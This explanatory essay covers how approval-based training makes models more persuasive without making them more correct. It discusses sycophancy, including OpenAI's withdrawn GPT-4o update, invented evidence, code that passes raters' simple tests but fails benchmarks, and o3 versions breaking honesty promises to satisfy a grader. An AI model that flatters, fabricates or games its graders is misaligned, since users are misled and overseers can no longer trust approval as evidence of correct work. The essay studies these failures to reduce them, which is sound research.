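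Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements. The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models.

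| | Rise in approval (points) | Mistaken judgements | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the specific reward, raters did worse than chance. In the programming task, approval and mistaken judgements rose by almost the same amount, as would happen if nearly all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs.

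Raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, against 540) and writing slightly more tests. The outputs had changed. The reading model had invented evidence before training too, but its inventions became more convincing and its arguments stopped contradicting themselves. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so raters depended on their own simple tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests.

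The design made this outcome fairly likely. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), which nobody can read properly in three minutes, so raters had to judge the argument more than the facts. The programming reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward to imitate how their raters worked, and its results correlated with a rater's judgments almost as strongly (0.59) as raters' judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

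A more serious challenge came in 2025, when Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reported bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The original results still show how readily hurried people approve a well-argued wrong answer, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary preference training produces such answers.

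### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

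OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so its view of how much the buttons contributed is a best guess.

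The problem got past several checks before the launch. Automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called wrong. The users' preference did not rule out the testers' concern, because users may have liked the model for its flattery.

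OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users tire of flattery or regret following bad advice. It would not help much when a user never discovers that an answer was wrong, because she can stay satisfied with it for years.

More recent models still show some of this problem. In a 2026 analysis quoted by the programmer Willison, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Raters have no answer key for these subjects either, though the analysis doesn't show that training on approval caused the sycophancy.

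### How a trait spreads without a reward of its own

A trait can become more common even if the reward never mentions it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. For a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer, one training step changes its average level by

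change = Cov(w, s)

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together.

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident (s = 1) and half don't (s = 0). If a training step multiplies the probability of confident answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9, the covariance is

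0.5 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.05

so the confident share rises from 50 to 55 percent. After ten such steps with the same ratio between the factors, it would be about 88 percent. The calculation is the same whether confidence caused the higher scores or merely accompanied good answers.

Soubki and colleagues showed that sycophancy can spread in this way even when the reward depends only on correctness. They trained a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and included a suggested answer in each prompt. The suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the training run. In a later test, the models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Those trained on suggestions that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or on no suggestions, did not. With four options, random guessing is right 25 percent of the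 time, so the models learned to defer only where deferring beat guessing. A stronger model that can do the arithmetic gains less from deferring, but it might still defer on questions that are hard for it.

### Models that side with the grader

A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and providing it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward-hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. A model that considers cheating on a test but refrains because a grader would notice is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves well, but its reason for doing so disappears when nobody is checking.

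Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used versions from early and late in a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty, and the other swapped their preferences. The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

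| Share that broke the promise | Documents say grader rewards finishing | Documents say grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points late in training. The average difference also trended upward during training across 14 coding tests where the preferences concerned only style, such as single or double quotation marks.

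These results are limited evidence about preference training because the grader in the documents was an automated code scorer rather than a person, and the tests covered only coding. The versions also lacked the safety training that a released model gets. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the model or on how much of this training it has had.

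If preference training does produce the habit, it will be hard to remove. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model optimising for the grader's approval behaves identically to one optimising for doing the job well whenever the grader rewards good work, so training has nothing to penalise. More varied training may make the problem worse, because guessing what the grader wants helps on every kind of test, while a trick for one kind is useless on the next. A toy mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that even an initially rare habit of reward-seeking can take over if the training is diverse enough. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) has since set out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause.

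If training teaches a model to produce whatever earns approval, the model might make more mistakes on outputs that people don't inspect. Supervisors who measure the rate of undetected errors only on closely watched outputs would then underestimate the overall rate.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration

The most direct remedy is to reward correct answers. Wen and colleagues also trained models this way, and those models gave more correct outputs and misled raters far less often when they were wrong.

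The main difficulty is finding out which answers are right. Mathematics and code often come with answers or tests, but a summary of a patient's history doesn't. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) offers a partial solution. It describes training a model on mathematics problems with rewards from an automated judge that estimates its own confidence and never sees the answer key. The results were indistinguishable from training on the key, while random rewards produced no improvement. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a judge can check the steps. On a question of taste or diagnosis, the judge may be misled by the same arguments as people.

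Correct answer keys also don't stop a model from learning to defer to users, as the arithmetic experiment showed. Developers should therefore include many training prompts in which the user's suggestion is wrong. If suggestions are right no more often than a guess would be, deferring earns no more reward than guessing. This may teach the model to ignore good suggestions, so developers should test the mixture too.

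A developer can reward calibration by having the model state a probability p that its answer is right and scoring it with

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model is right on 70 percent of such questions, it earns an average of 0.79 by stating 70 percent and only 0.70 by stating 100 percent, so bluffing costs it something. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues added a score of this kind to a reward for correctness and found that calibration improved without any loss of accuracy. This again requires known answers. Users may also like the result less, just as first-person hedges made people less willing to use a medical assistant.

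### Controlling for length and style

If raters reward length or confidence for its own sake, the developer can subtract that part of the score:

adjusted reward = original reward − λ × strength of the trait

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Soubki and colleagues suggested this remedy but did not test it. There is stronger evidence that a remedy is needed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site learned to write long answers of lower quality. In 2024, Chatbot Arena began publishing rankings that adjust for length and formatting, and some models ranked differently as a result.

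A penalty on length also discourages answers that need to be long, such as a full list of drug interactions. And developers can only penalise traits they have thought of. If the reward model can no longer give higher scores to long answers, it may give them to answers with bullet points, or with a calm and authoritative tone that nobody has learned to measure. One way to limit both problems is to show raters two versions of an answer with the same content but different styles, and penalise only the styles that lead raters to approve more wrong answers.

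### Giving raters time, tools and known errors

Spending ten minutes on each judgement instead of one multiplies the wage bill by ten. For 100,000 comparisons, the work rises from about 1,700 hours to 17,000. A developer can reduce the cost by reserving the long reviews for answers that are hard to check and would do harm if wrong.

Giving raters more time may not be enough. The specific reward in the reading experiment came from people who had judged arguments with no time limit, and approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points, though the reported bugs make that result hard to interpret. Tools can help raters. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and people who used it wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. But Wen and colleagues note that most researchers who build such tools haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.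 A critic model trained on human approval could also mislead the raters it assists.

Planting known errors in the raters' queue is comparatively cheap and directly measures f, the share of wrong answers that raters approve. With about 42 independent wrong answers from each version of the model, a developer has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in f from 30 to 60 percent, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The errors have to come from the model under test, and experts have to confirm them, which is the main expense. If approval and f both rise, the developer should stop treating the approval score as a sign of progress until the raters have better tools.

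### Keeping trust scores out of the objective

The GPT-4o update is the best argument against training on whether users liked an answer. But leaving this signal out loses useful information because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Developers can keep most of the benefit by having people check whether disliked answers were wrong or merely unwelcome, and training only on the verified findings. That takes far more work than feeding in millions of clicks, so it will cover far fewer cases.

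Removing trust and engagement scores from the reward isn't enough if managers then use those scores to choose which version to release. Suppose a team trains ten versions with a clean reward and releases the one that users rate highest. If the versions differ in how much they flatter users, the team is more likely to pick a flattering one, and repeating this with every release has much the same effect as training on the ratings. User trials are still useful for finding faults, but managers should not decide a launch on the basis of a higher trust score.

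After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a launch even when user trials look good. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training as well as at the end, so that a developer can stop training before a trait dominates.

Developers have a fair chance of reducing a failure once they have a good test for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods significantly reduced these problems while largely preserving the model's general ability, and they outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents were improving scores on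 existing tests, so they would miss a persuasive style that no test covers.

Developers can also reward good traits directly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. On one open model, the improvement carried over to new subjects and other safety tests, but the results on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

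### Whether an unintended effect can be manipulation

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted GPT-4o to fuel people's anger, so the update was an accident under accounts of manipulation that require the manipulator to intend a mistake. Klenk's account instead depends on disregard for whether a method of influence reveals reasons. Training on approval looks more suspect under that account, because it rewards an answer for winning over a rater regardless of how the answer did so.

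Making an explanation clearer can make it more persuasive without manipulating raters. The approval rates for right answers (h) and wrong answers (f) help to distinguish the cases. If clearer writing raises h from 90 to 95 percent and lowers f, it helps raters judge. If it raises only f, it exploits them. If it raises both, the developer has to weigh rejecting fewer right answers against approving more wrong ones, as with any other cue.

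It is harder to say whether the model itself intends anything. Some o3 versions wrote out reasoning that put the grader's wishes ahead of the user's request, which at least resembles a plan to please. The developer is responsible either way, because it chose the reward, can measure its effects and can change it, and the user can do none of these things.

A developer's responsibility for how approval training changes trust depends on what it knows. Before anyone had measured the effect, a company could plausibly treat a rise in approval as good news. That excuse is weaker now that the risk is public and a test with a few dozen wrong answers per version can reveal a large effect. A company that doesn't test for the effect is negligent. If it finds the effect and releases the model anyway, it is choosing that effect, even if it never set out to produce it.

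If a developer finds that a version makes people miss more errors, it should withhold or withdraw that version from supervised work until it has fixed the cause. It should also tell customers which outputs were affected and when, because the errors that users approved are still in patient records, accounts and code. Most companies would rather announce only the fix, and this notice will reduce customers' trust in them somewhat, but hospitals and software teams can't recheck past work unless they know they need to. The developer's own raters approved answers from the same version, so the developer should recheck those judgements before using them to train the next model.
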